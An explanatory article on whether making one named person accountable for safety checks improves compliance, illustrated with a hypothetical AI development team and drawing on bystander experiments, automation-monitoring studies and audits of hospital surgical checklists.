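# Does making one named person accountable for safety checks improve compliance in AI development teams?

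## What it means to make one person accountable for a safety check

Named accountability means that one identified person must answer for whether a particular check was done, and done properly. A safety check is a defined step, such as a test, a review or a sign-off, meant to catch a hazard before work proceeds. Hospitals, banks, audit firms, software companies and AI developers have all tried versions of this arrangement. The usual argument for it is that when a duty belongs to a whole group, each member can easily leave it undone. Whether naming one person solves this problem is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what else the arrangement includes.

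A hypothetical team of eight engineers releases a new version of an AI model every two weeks. Company rules require "the team" to test each version for dangerous behaviour before release, and all eight engineers know this. Before one release, two of them assume that the colleague who ran the last test has run this one too. That colleague is fixing a bug and assumes that someone with free time has taken it on. The version is released untested, and no manager can say which engineer broke the rule.

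Now the company rewrites the rule so that Dana, one of the eight, must make sure the test happens. If it doesn't, everyone will know she was responsible, and Dana knows this on Thursday, while she can still get it done. But the new rule doesn't specify whether she can hold back the release if the model fails, whether anyone reads her results, or what happens to her if she skips the test.

### Responsibility, accountability and authority

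Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. Several people can share it, and a person can hold it without having to answer for the result. Accountability means also having to answer to somebody for the result. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on accountability at work, makes the same distinction: accountability requires an outside audience, while a responsible person may have only their own standards to meet.

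The political scientist Mark Bovens gives the fullest definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity. Openness alone is not enough. If Dana posts her test logs where any employee could read them, she has been transparent, but she is not accountable to anyone unless a particular person reads the logs and can question her about them.

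Authority is the power to order a check, fix any problems found, or stop work until the check is done. Aviation guidance separates authority from responsibility. Under the *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, each airline or similar organisation has an "accountable executive" with final authority over safety issues, including the authority to stop the operation. This executive can delegate the daily running of the safety system but not accountability for it, so the person who does the work and the person accountable for it are usually different people.

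In many organisations the three fall to different people. Dana may be responsible for the test while her manager answers to the board for it and a product director decides when the model ships. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that an accountable person may not have caused the harm, because an organisation or a court may pick someone for their rank, their ability to explain what happened or their ability to pay. That can be reasonable for a chief executive, who could have ordered things otherwise, but much less so for a junior engineer who reported a failed test to a director who shipped the model anyway.

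The accountable person must also be independent of the managers whose schedule or budget the check may hurt, and authority does not guarantee this. ICAO advises that the safety manager, who runs the system for the executive, should, where possible, have no direct part in delivering the product or service. Dana would not meet that standard because she writes code for the release she is testing.

### What can come with the name

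"We put someone's name on it" can describe at least four changes, and an organisation may make any of them without the others.

1. Assigning the task. Dana now knows that the test is hers to run or to arrange. This removes confusion and nothing else.
2. Giving authority. Dana can demand computing time for the test and can delay the release.
3. Exposing her to scrutiny. Somebody will look at what she did, knowing that it was she who did it, and may ask her to explain.
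4. Threatening a sanction. Dana faces a penalty for failing, such as a fine, dismissal or prosecution.

Accountability can involve both having to give reasons and being identifiable, and researchers can test the two separately. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) had 150 students write a short essay and then grade it themselves. A third expected to justify their grades to an expert reader under their own names, a third expected to justify them in writing but anonymously, and the rest had nothing to justify. On an 11-point scale, the named students gave themselves 7.21 on average, the anonymous ones 7.94 and the unaccountable ones 8.27. The gap between the last two groups was small enough to be chance, so having to give reasons made little difference unless students were also identifiable. The experiment concerns modesty about one's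 own essay, though, and a lower grade is not necessarily more accurate. It supports the idea that being identifiable matters, but it doesn't show that identifiable engineers run more tests.

A person whom an organisation names as accountable may also not feel accountable. Hall and colleagues treat accountability as the expectation that an audience will evaluate one's conduct and that rewards or penalties may follow. Naming someone in a policy document that nobody opens may not create that expectation. In one field study they review, closer monitoring by managers increased employees' sense of being accountable, which suggests that the third item on the list needs somebody's continuing effort as well as a rule.

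Real cases mix the four in different proportions. Assigning a code review to one engineer mostly changes the task, publishing an auditor's name mostly changes scrutiny, and a law that can send an executive to prison adds a sanction. A finding about one of these cases does not carry over to another. For example, if prosecution fails to reduce deaths in factories, that is weak evidence about whether Dana would run her test more reliably once it was hers.

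### Why a shared duty goes undone

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act instead. A person may believe that someone else will act or already has, or may feel less responsible for the outcome. The classic experiments studied bystanders at emergencies, and researchers have begun to look for the same effect in teams of AI agents.

Evidence for the second comes from *Losing Control in Social Situations*, a study of a game in which players risked losing points. Players reported a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its results, when another player was present. The drop was the same however many points they lost, whereas it should have grown with the loss if they had merely been looking for someone to blame. The researchers therefore propose that another person's presence weakens the feeling while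 people are still planning and acting. For a safety check, this would mean naming the responsible person beforehand, because naming them afterwards can't change how they felt at the time. The game measured only how much control people felt, not whether they neglect a duty.

Eight people who each feel less responsible for a test may be as likely to get it run as one person who feels fully responsible, if they decide independently. Suppose that Dana, once named, runs the test nine times in ten. Eight unnamed engineers would match her if each had only a 25% chance of running it, because the chance that all eight fail to is 0.75^8, or about 10%. They would do worse than her only if diffusion of responsibility pushed each engineer's chance below 25%. But the engineers may not decide independently, because each may skip the test on the same assumption that one of the other seven has run it. If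 they all reason alike, the team's chance of running the test falls towards that of a single unnamed engineer.

Machine learning adds a difficulty, because a harm can arise from many people's work, which makes it hard to say whose fault it was. Cooper and colleagues describe this with the phrase "many hands", which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. A model's dangerous answer might trace back to the people who gathered its data, trained it or chose the tests. Cooper and colleagues argue that any workable scheme has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The statement "Dana is accountable for the test" specifies who is accountable and perhaps half of what for, but not to whom or under which circumstances.

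### What one name can make worse

Overload is the best documented of the risks. Several studies in the review by Hall and colleagues link accountability to job tension, and some link it to emotional exhaustion and depressed mood, although others link it to job satisfaction. One found that having control over one's own work cancelled the harmful effects on tension and strain. If that holds for engineers, the worst arrangement would give Dana the task, the scrutiny and the threat but no say over how or when to test. In a study of auditors from the same review, performance declined as tasks grew more complex, both among those with high accountability but little knowledge and among those with a lot of knowledge but little accountability. Picking a knowledgeable person and making them answerable may therefore each be of limited use without the other.

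Making one person accountable also creates a single point of failure. Dana might go on holiday, resign, or be wrong about which tests matter. A deputy can take over if she is away or leaves, but if she is wrong about the tests, the team needs someone who will disagree with her.

Another risk is box-ticking, where the check satisfies whoever is watching but finds nothing. Hall and colleagues describe an established pattern in which people who must justify a choice tend to think harder if they don't know their audience's views, but tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend if they know what the audience wants. If Dana's manager plainly wants a pass before Friday, she can find a version of the test that the model passes. It may also matter whether she has to justify how she reached a decision (process accountability) or answer only for the result (outcome accountability). Researchers long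 favoured process accountability, partly because answering only for results invites shortcuts, but the review includes experiments in which outcome accountability produced better decisions on complex judgements. Since a skipped test usually has no visible consequence, outcome accountability alone would usually leave Dana unpunished for skipping it.

Sanctions may lead people to hide mistakes. People who learn only after acting that they must account for what they did tend to defend it, and a penalty makes admitting a mistake riskier. The threat that gets Dana to run this week's test may also keep her from mentioning that she misconfigured last month's. To keep fear from discouraging reports, ICAO recommends confidential channels for reporting hazards and allows authorities to waive enforcement against people who report errors.

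The risk that most directly weakens the case for naming one person is that Dana's colleagues may stop looking for problems themselves. Each engineer could already assume that one of the seven others had dealt with the test, but now they have a much better reason not to look, because it is officially Dana's job. If the other seven used to notice odd behaviour in passing and mention it, the team may now run its formal test every time and still catch fewer problems. ICAO's answer is to write down safety duties for everyone whose work affects safety, and to divide them to minimise gaps and overlaps. However, reducing overlaps also means fewer people check the same thing, and how much of that checking to give up is a matter of judgement.

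### How to tell whether it worked

Compliance means carrying out a required check properly and on time, which is different from recording that it was done. Success can be measured at four levels, each harder to reach and observe than the last. The first is that the check is done at all. The second is that it is done on time. If Dana runs a test on the Monday after a Friday release, the test still appears in the log, but it could not have protected anyone over the weekend. The third is that the check is done well enough to catch the hazard if there is one. The fourth is that harm decreases.

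Success on a lower measure doesn't guarantee success on a higher one, and improving one can worsen the other. A strict deadline, for example, can get tests done on time but make them superficial. Most organisations can count completed checks from their own records, but very few can show a fall in harm. If one release in 200 causes serious trouble and Dana's team makes 25 releases a year, it should expect one such event every eight years. Halving the risk would make that one every sixteen years, a difference no one could detect by watching a single team for two or three years. Evidence about harm therefore has to come from large numbers of teams, hospitals or factories, or from fields where accidents are more common.

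How much a result can prove depends on the type of study. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which teams get a named person, so with enough teams the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. In an observational study, researchers compare teams that decided for themselves whether to name someone, and the teams that did may already have been more careful.

Difference-in-differences is an observational method that removes part of this problem by comparing the change over time in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar, unaffected group. If on-time testing rises from 60% to 80% in teams newly required to name one accountable person, and from 62% to 74% in other teams, the estimated effect is 20 minus 12, or 8 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the rule. Researchers can never observe that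 directly, but it is more plausible if the two groups changed at similar rates in earlier years.

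## Laboratory experiments on answering for a check and on sharing one

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to perform a duty alone or share it, then measure what each person does. But the duty lasts about an hour, and nobody gets hurt if a participant neglects it. Experiments can therefore show whether people carry out a check and how thoroughly, but they provide almost no evidence about whether making one person responsible reduces harm.

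### One bystander or five

The classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility concerns an emergency rather than a routine check. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) seated each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and stopped waiting after six minutes.

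The main comparison involved 52 women, who believed that they were the only listener, one of two, or one of five.

| Listeners, including the participant | Participants | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

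The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula for the victim's chance of getting help, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each listener's chance of reporting and n is the number of listeners. For five listeners, each with a 31% chance of reporting, it gives 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. By the end of the seizure, five such listeners were about as likely to get the victim help as one who thought she was alone, but they were much slower. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a single listener would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all. The formula also assumes that listeners decide independently, as they did in their separate rooms. Engineers who can see each other carrying on as normal may all wait.

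Many of the students who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that they were still undecided about what to do rather than indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that they knew others were listening but that this had not affected their behaviour. If engineers are no better at noticing how others influence them, they may sincerely but wrongly tell a manager that they are not leaving the tests to one another.

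However, the experiment did not study the effect of naming one person as responsible. A woman who thought she was the only listener had no one else to rely on, whereas a named engineer like Dana has seven colleagues who could also run the test. To study naming, the researchers would have needed to tell one of five listeners that emergencies were her job.

Many later studies also found that people were less likely to help when others were present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of this research, treats dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies separately. An earlier experiment by Fischer's group shows why that distinction could matter. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. The Psychologist reports that when the man was small and skinny, 50% of people sitting alone went to help her, but only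 6% of those sitting with another apparent participant did. When he was large and brutish, the effect nearly disappeared, with figures of 44% and 40%.

When danger is obvious, people may be less likely to doubt that someone has to act. A test that nobody has run yet gives no visible sign of danger, so routine safety checks are probably closer to the case of the skinny man, where the presence of other people made the most difference.

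### Two people watching one machine

Checking a machine's output resembles a safety test more closely than rescuing a stranger does. Airlines have two pilots watch the instruments, and hospitals often have two nurses check a drug dose, for much the same reason that engineers install spare components. If two components each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, both fail together one time in a hundred. But two people who know about each other are not independent. Each may put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing.

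*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, worked for 48 minutes in a simulated chemical plant control room. They did sums to order chemicals, worked valves to change a coolant, and watched an automatic system that diagnosed the state of successive reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings within a few seconds. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that the person beside them was checking the same 144 diagnoses and that only the pair's combined result would count.

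People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, the pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked. With so few participants, the gap between 125 and 112 could be due to chance.

The second checker may well have added something, though only about half the benefit expected if both people had kept up the solo rate of 78% independently of each other. At that rate, both would have skipped the same diagnosis only about 5% of the time, so together they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The pairs covered 125, roughly halfway between that and the solo figure of 112. These results support a weaker conclusion than that of Cymek and colleagues, who conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person.

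The trend within the session is more worrying than the averages. Lone participants checked slightly more over time and participants with partners slightly less, so most of the pairs' advantage disappeared after about the first eight minutes. The automatic system never made a mistake, so nothing reminded participants why checking mattered. However, participants with partners may have spent the time they saved on the other two tasks, for which the paper gives no results. If so, "loafing" is a harsh word. They rated themselves no less motivated than those working alone.

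Larger groups could do worse than one person. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004), from work on guarding nuclear sites, in which each added person makes individuals about 15% less reliable. Suppose a lone checker catches 90% of faults and each extra colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three checkers would together catch about 94%, but five would catch only 83%. The 15-point drop is assumed rather than measured, and it can't continue indefinitely, since with seven checkers everyone's rate would be zero.

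In a larger experiment, adding a second person had no detectable benefit. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes 144 students flying simulated flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to respond to a gauge or to a point on the map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, all of which participants could have caught by checking instruments they knew were accurate. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. But the co-pilot was poorly placed to help. Both members of a pair had to monitor the flight, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems.

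Cymek then tested a remedy in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments in which people monitored a machine for failures, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners expected an evaluation of the team only, while others expected feedback on their own performance. Those who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so two of them together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs of them found more failures than one person did.

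This finding suggests an alternative to naming one person. Both members of a successful pair were accountable, in the mild sense that they expected to hear how each of them had done. A company could copy this by recording which of its eight engineers ran which test and going through the record with each of them. That would keep several people checking, which the company might lose by giving the whole job to Dana. It would still need a rule about who tests what, because an engineer who is busy with a bug can easily forget that a test is theirs. The participants could hardly forget, since their task was on the screen in front of them.

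Cymek also led *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment on social loafing in teams of people and robots. The journalist Susan Pinker writes in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* that the experiment found a person working alongside a robot is less likely to focus on details than one working alone.

### Telling people that they must check

People can also leave a check to the machine they are supposed to be checking. In another experiment from the NASA report, Skitka had 80 students do the flight task with or without the automated aid. The aid did not flag six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 among students without it. The more strongly students agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more events they tended to miss. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events,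 compared with 84 for students without it.

In the experiment with one- and two-person crews, Skitka also varied the training to test whether it helps to tell people that checking is part of their job.

| What the crew heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify what the aid tells you | 3.84 |
| You must verify what the aid tells you | 3.31 |
| You must verify it, and here is how people come to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 |

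Only the crews who heard about over-reliance did reliably better than the others. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and no version of the training reduced how many events crews missed when the aid gave no alert.

A rule that "Dana must run the test" resembles the instruction in the second line of the table, which had little effect. The comparison is not exact, because participants flying alone already knew the job was theirs, whereas assigning the test to Dana would clear up confusion about whose job it is. But once everyone knows that, repeating that the test is compulsory may achieve less than spending an hour on how such tests go wrong.

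None of Skitka's crews had to answer to anyone for checking. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied accountability among pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make the same two kinds of error. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

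Mosier and colleagues found the link between feeling accountable and checking more only in a later analysis, and they had not assigned the feeling at random. Conscientious pilots may simply feel more accountable and also check more. The experimenters' demand may also have added little to what professional pilots already felt, since they answer to airlines and regulators every working day. Other experiments found more benefit from imposed accountability. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that it can improve performance. These results would be compatible if imposed accountability works only when it makes people feel more accountable than before, but that is a conjecture. If it is right, naming an engineer who already feels responsible for a safety check would change less than naming one who had assumed it was someone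 else's job.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Accountability may change how people think as well as how hard they work. Wilkins cites experiments from the 1980s by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which accountability reduced certain biases and encouraged more complex thought. The review by Hall and colleagues suggests that a manager who wants this effect from Dana should not let her know which result would be convenient.

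The manager also has to choose whether to hold Dana accountable for her process or for the outcome. A common worry is that judging people by results makes them anxious, which leads to worse decisions. They may stick with a failing plan because they have already put so much into it, or consider fewer options. On that view, Dana should answer for whether her test was sound, not for whether the released model later misbehaved.

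In a ten-month forecasting tournament, organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both, or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than those accountable for neither. Accountability for accuracy improved forecasts more than accountability for reasoning did, and the gap grew over the months. But forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively, which made the people observing them more accurate. Those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

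The tournament favors outcome accountability because forecasters, unlike Dana, eventually find out whether they were right. Her company could plant known faults in some versions of the model and hold her accountable for how many she finds, much as Skitka planted wrong instructions in the automated aid. It would also have reason to review her method, because the other seven engineers could learn something from how she tests but very little from her score.

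## Surgical checklists and who leads them

In most of the laboratory experiments, the people who shared a check had equal rank. Operating theatres have a steep hierarchy, and hospitals often give the safety check to someone near the bottom of it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team goes through it aloud in three stages, described in *Guidelines for Safe Surgery* (WHO, 2009). At sign-in, before the anaesthetic, staff confirm who the patient is and which operation the patient has agreed to, and ask about allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding. At time-out, just before the first incision, team members introduce themselves and confirm the patient, the procedure and where to cut. The surgeon says which steps are critical, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist raises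 any concerns specific to the patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile and the equipment works. At sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge, needle or instrument is missing, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

WHO's *Implementation Manual* says that "a single person must be made responsible" for ticking the boxes on the surgical checklist. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Tan, Ngwayi and colleagues, 2021) quotes WHO guidance that gives this coordinator authority, at least on paper, to stop the team from moving on until each step is satisfactory, and says the coordinator should use it. WHO warns that this may irritate colleagues, so hospitals should choose the person carefully. Many choose the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, fetching supplies and keeping records.

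*Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The hospital study compared periods before and after the checklist was introduced, so other improvements may explain part of the fall, and it can't show whether it matters who leads the checklist. The studies of checklist leadership measure compliance rather than harm to patients.

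### Ticked boxes and completed checks

How often teams use the checklist varies widely. In *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, Melekie and Getahun (2015) reviewed the records of 282 operations at the University of Gondar Hospital in Ethiopia and found a checklist for 39.7% of them, although the hospital had reported using it every time. In *Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*, Sendlhofer, Mosbacher and colleagues (2015) counted forms at the University Hospital Graz in Austria, first in a pilot unit and later across all 44 theatres. Both hospitals had named the circulating nurse as coordinator.

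| Hospital and date | Operations | Form used | Used forms that were complete | Operations with a complete form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gondar, early 2013 | 282 | 39.7% | 63.4% | 25% |
| Graz pilot, June 2011 | 175 | 77.1% | 36.3% | 28% |
| Graz pilot, November 2011 | 130 | 99.2% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Graz, February 2013 | 253 | 95.3% | 81.7% | 78% |
| Graz, November 2013 | 273 | 91.9% | 60.6% | 56% |
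| Graz, June 2014 | 257 | 89.9% | 53.2% | 48% |

By November of the Graz pilot, compliance was near-perfect if measured by the number of forms, but had collapsed if only complete forms were counted. Quality managers were in the theatre for the first week of the June run, which may have raised compliance. Some of the decline after February 2013 may come from a change of method, because the first hospital-wide audit relied on staff remembering how many forms they had completed and later audits collected the forms.

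All these figures come from paperwork, and a team may also do a check without ticking its box. Tan and colleagues placed trained observers in one operating theatre at each of five Chinese hospitals to see what teams actually did during 860 operations. Staff had signed every form as fully completed, but the observers saw teams do 87% of the 17 items that China's official form shares with WHO's. Tan and colleagues also cite an American survey in which nearly 40% of respondents admitted to ticking boxes ahead of time.

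The gap can be much wider. *Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics and communication for reflexive feedback* (Surendran, Bonaconsa and colleagues, 2024) describes ten operations at a hospital in south India that reported better compliance than the researchers saw. Teams referred to the checklist in three of the ten. During another, the observer watched a trainee anaesthetist sign a set of forms that included the checklist, blank except for the patient's details.

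Asking the responsible person doesn't reliably show whether a team complies either. O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical checklists*, surveyed 107 theatre staff at an Irish hospital where nurses were responsible for completing the checklist. Nurses most often strongly agreed that teams used the complete checklist for every operation, while anaesthetists most often strongly disagreed. Staff in all three professions most often strongly disagreed that everyone stops and listens. Nurses may know more than anaesthetists about whether the form is complete, but being responsible for it also gives them more reason to believe that it is.

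### Nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons in the lead

Tan and colleagues recorded who led each time-out, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of leaders. Nurses always led at two of the five hospitals. Anaesthetists led at the other three, although a surgeon or nurse led about a third of the time at one of them, hospital D. Hospital D also had inspectors who could turn up at any operation, so the table below lists it separately and pools the other four.

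| Item | Nurse-led (2 hospitals, 400 operations) | Anaesthetist-led (2 hospitals, 260 operations) | Hospital D, with inspectors (200 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon: critical or unusual steps | 16% | 53% | 100% |
| Surgeon: length of operation | 18% | 80% | 100% |
| Surgeon: expected blood loss | 16% | 77% | 100% |
| Nurse: sterility | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Nurse: equipment | 99% | 75% | 100% |
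| All 17 items on the official form | 82% | 86% | 100% |

Where nurses led the checklist, the team heard each of the surgeon's three items in about one operation in six. Where anaesthetists led, the team heard each item in at least half of operations, even excluding hospital D. Tan and colleagues suggest that Chinese nurses, who have lower status, may be unwilling to interrupt a surgeon. Results from one nurse-led hospital support this explanation. Surgeons there stopped what they were doing and took part in every time-out, yet their three items came up in only 8% to 11% of operations. Inattention can't explain these low rates, but they could have occurred because nurses didn't ask the questions.

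The nurses' own items show the opposite pattern. Teams at the nurse-led hospitals nearly always confirmed sterility and equipment, while those at the two anaesthetist-led hospitals omitted each about a quarter of the time. The two groups completed similar shares of the whole form. Leaders may be good at covering what they and their close colleagues know but less persistent about the rest. If so, changing the leader partly changes which items get missed.

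The comparison is also weaker than its statistics suggest. Tan and colleagues calculate a probability below one in 10,000 that the difference in the surgeon's items arose by chance, but they treat the 860 operations as independent when they came from only five hospitals, each with its own habits. If the two nurse-led hospitals happened to have the most impatient surgeons, the result would look the same. The hospitals also did different kinds of surgery. Orthopaedic operations made up 196 of the 200 at hospital D and 10 of the 200 at one of the nurse-led hospitals.

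Hospital D did best by a wide margin. It had voluntarily set up inspections, hoping to gain points in a national ranking, and staff who did not engage with the checklist risked a fine of about 15 US dollars and a mention in their annual appraisal. It also had the least consistent leadership of the five hospitals, so inspections are a more likely explanation for its record than having one fixed leader. The penalty seems to have applied to anyone who failed to take part. This resembles Cymek's experiment, in which both partners kept checking when each expected individual feedback. Data from one hospital can't show whether the inspections would have been enough without the fine.

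Tan and colleagues report that a group of hospitals led by Peking Union Medical College Hospital tried to establish the circulating nurse as checklist leader and failed. The group then gave the time-out to anaesthetists, whom it considered stronger leaders. Teams at four hospitals later completed over 80% of the form at every stage, whereas a 2012 survey had found a full-completion rate of only 33% at sign-out. But the relaunch also cut the form from 33 items to 22, which would make it easier to finish regardless of who led.

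The University Hospital Basel in Switzerland asked surgeons, who have the most authority in the room, to start both the time-out and the sign-out. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019) report that teams completed each item in 96% to 100% of the 72 time-outs observed, but carried out only seven of the 32 observed sign-outs correctly. In most of the other 25, the surgeon or the nurses had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere.

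Assigning the surgeon to lead worked at time-out but failed at sign-out, in the same hospital and under the same rule. At time-out the surgeon is in the room and can't begin without the team, but by sign-out the surgeon has finished and may have another patient waiting. Even at time-out, somebody else often took over the surgeon's part. The paper gives two different figures, 58% and 75%, for how often surgeons made the opening call. Staff could see the observers and remarked on their presence in about a fifth of cases, so Basel's ordinary time-outs may be less thorough than the observed ones.

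### The power to stop the room

Surendran and colleagues showed their findings to staff at the Indian hospital and asked why teams so rarely used the checklist. A surgeon said that the circulating nurse is sometimes the most junior person and "a little scared to tell everybody to stop". The surgeon had seen teams override the nurse and carry on, including in operations he or she took part in. Staff blamed nurses' lack of confidence and high turnover, and proposed to "empower" the nurses.

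Nurses need authority as well as confidence, because a surgeon can keep cutting after a nurse speaks up. The observers' notes suggest that nurses at this hospital weren't timid in general. Rooms went quiet when a senior surgeon was present, but in one operation a scrub nurse, who passes instruments to the surgeon, told a trainee surgeon to hold a needle more gently, and the trainee nodded and tried again.

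O'Connor and colleagues argue that giving the checklist to the circulating nurse reduces diffusion of responsibility, but only if senior colleagues support her. They tested neither claim. In their survey, nurses were more likely than doctors to see obstacles to using the checklist, including staff who weren't assertive enough, and one respondent mentioned intimidation by senior staff. The nurse is like an engineer who can object to a launch but can't prevent it. Dana would be in a similar position if the rules let her delay a release but no director had ever accepted a delay.

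A hospital can give the check to someone who already has the power to stop the work. In *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist*, an interview study in several countries, an American surgeon reported leading the time-out because nobody could start without the surgeon, who could therefore make the whole room stop. The surgeon had seen nurses try to lead it and thought that wasn't working. But a nurse in New Zealand worried that if a surgeon races through the list, a nursing student who notices a mistake is unlikely to say so.

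Surgeons also lack independence, since the check delays their own work. In *The surgical safety checklist*, a survey of gynaecological surgery teams, nurses and anaesthetists ranked the surgeon's eagerness to start as the main obstacle to a proper time-out, while gynaecologists blamed the number of operations. *A survey of surgical team members' awareness and perceptions* covered gynaecological and obstetric teams, and 77.9% of participants rated surgeons as the least compliant group. Nurses in that survey were the most aware of the checklist, and their managers had ordered them to use it. Both surveys collected opinions rather than observations, and colleagues may be inclined to blame surgeons, but the gynaecologists' own explanation also points to pressure to start the next case.

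A hospital choosing a single checklist leader has to trade authority against independence. The surgeon has the most authority and the strongest reason to hurry, while the circulating nurse has less reason to hurry and can't easily make anyone wait. Anaesthetists have enough standing to question a surgeon, but O'Connor and colleagues found that the time-out often came when anaesthetists were busy with the patient's airway.

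Some hospitals in New Zealand divide the job of leading the checklist. An anaesthetist interviewed for the international study described a rule under which the anaesthetist leads the sign-in, the surgeon the time-out and the nurse the sign-out. The anaesthetist said the rule had improved the team's engagement, but that impression is the only evidence that it works. The rule still puts one person in charge of each stage, and it matches the leader to the stage better than having one person lead all three. It might have helped in Basel, where the surgeon was often gone by sign-out, though not in the cases where the nurses had left as well.

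### Pressure from above in Croatia

Krstulović and colleagues tested a different approach at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia, keeping the coordinator but also involving the people above them. When the hospital launched its checklist in 2023, the written procedure made the coordinator, usually a circulating nurse or theatre technician, "personally accountable" under Croatian law for a complete and accurate form. A year later, the average form was 78% complete, so naming an accountable person had evidently not been enough to get the forms finished.

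The hospital then took three measures in 2024. In April, the director sent a letter saying the checklist was mandatory. In August, quality staff met each department head and head nurse to repeat the message. In December, they reviewed each department's results with its head as part of the annual internal audit. Average completeness rose to 86% after the letter, 92% after the meetings and 95% after the audit, across a total of 1,437 forms.

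The study can't isolate the effect of accountability on the rise. The coordinator's formal accountability was the same throughout. There was no comparison hospital, so some of the improvement may have come as staff grew used to a form that was still fairly new. Each measure was added to the previous ones, so the final figure reflects all three. Each also combined several possible causes: a reminder, visible interest from senior people, an offer of extra training and, at the audit, feedback on results. WHO lists active leadership, training and feedback among the things that help hospitals adopt the checklist, and any of them could work without making anyone feel more answerable.

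A hospital could separate the effects by sending the same letters and holding the same meetings and audits in every department, but naming a coordinator only in departments chosen at random. It would also need observers, because Krstulović and colleagues measured only how fully staff filled in the forms, and a warning from the director might lead a nurse to ask more questions or only to tick more boxes.

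One part of the results hints that pressure from above works better when the named person can complete the task alone. The section listing the staff present, which the coordinator can fill in without help, went from 71% to 100% complete after the director's letter and stayed there. The sign-out section needs the team's attention when the nurse has several other jobs to do. It went from 70% to 75% after the letter and had reached only 88% a year later. In earlier interviews, the same researchers had found that the hospital's hierarchy shifted responsibility for the checklist onto junior staff. Pressing them harder would probably have helped with the staff list, but the sign-out depends on colleagues they can't command.

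### A second checker instead of a leader

Hospitals rely on a second nurse instead of a single leader for many drug checks. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it.

But the second nurse rarely worked independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse gave the second an idea of the right answer before she looked. The policy succeeded in getting nurses to do the checks, but Westbrook and colleagues found that primed checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors, compared with one nurse checking alone. Primed checks took 6.4 minutes each on average, or about 107 hours of work for every thousand doses.

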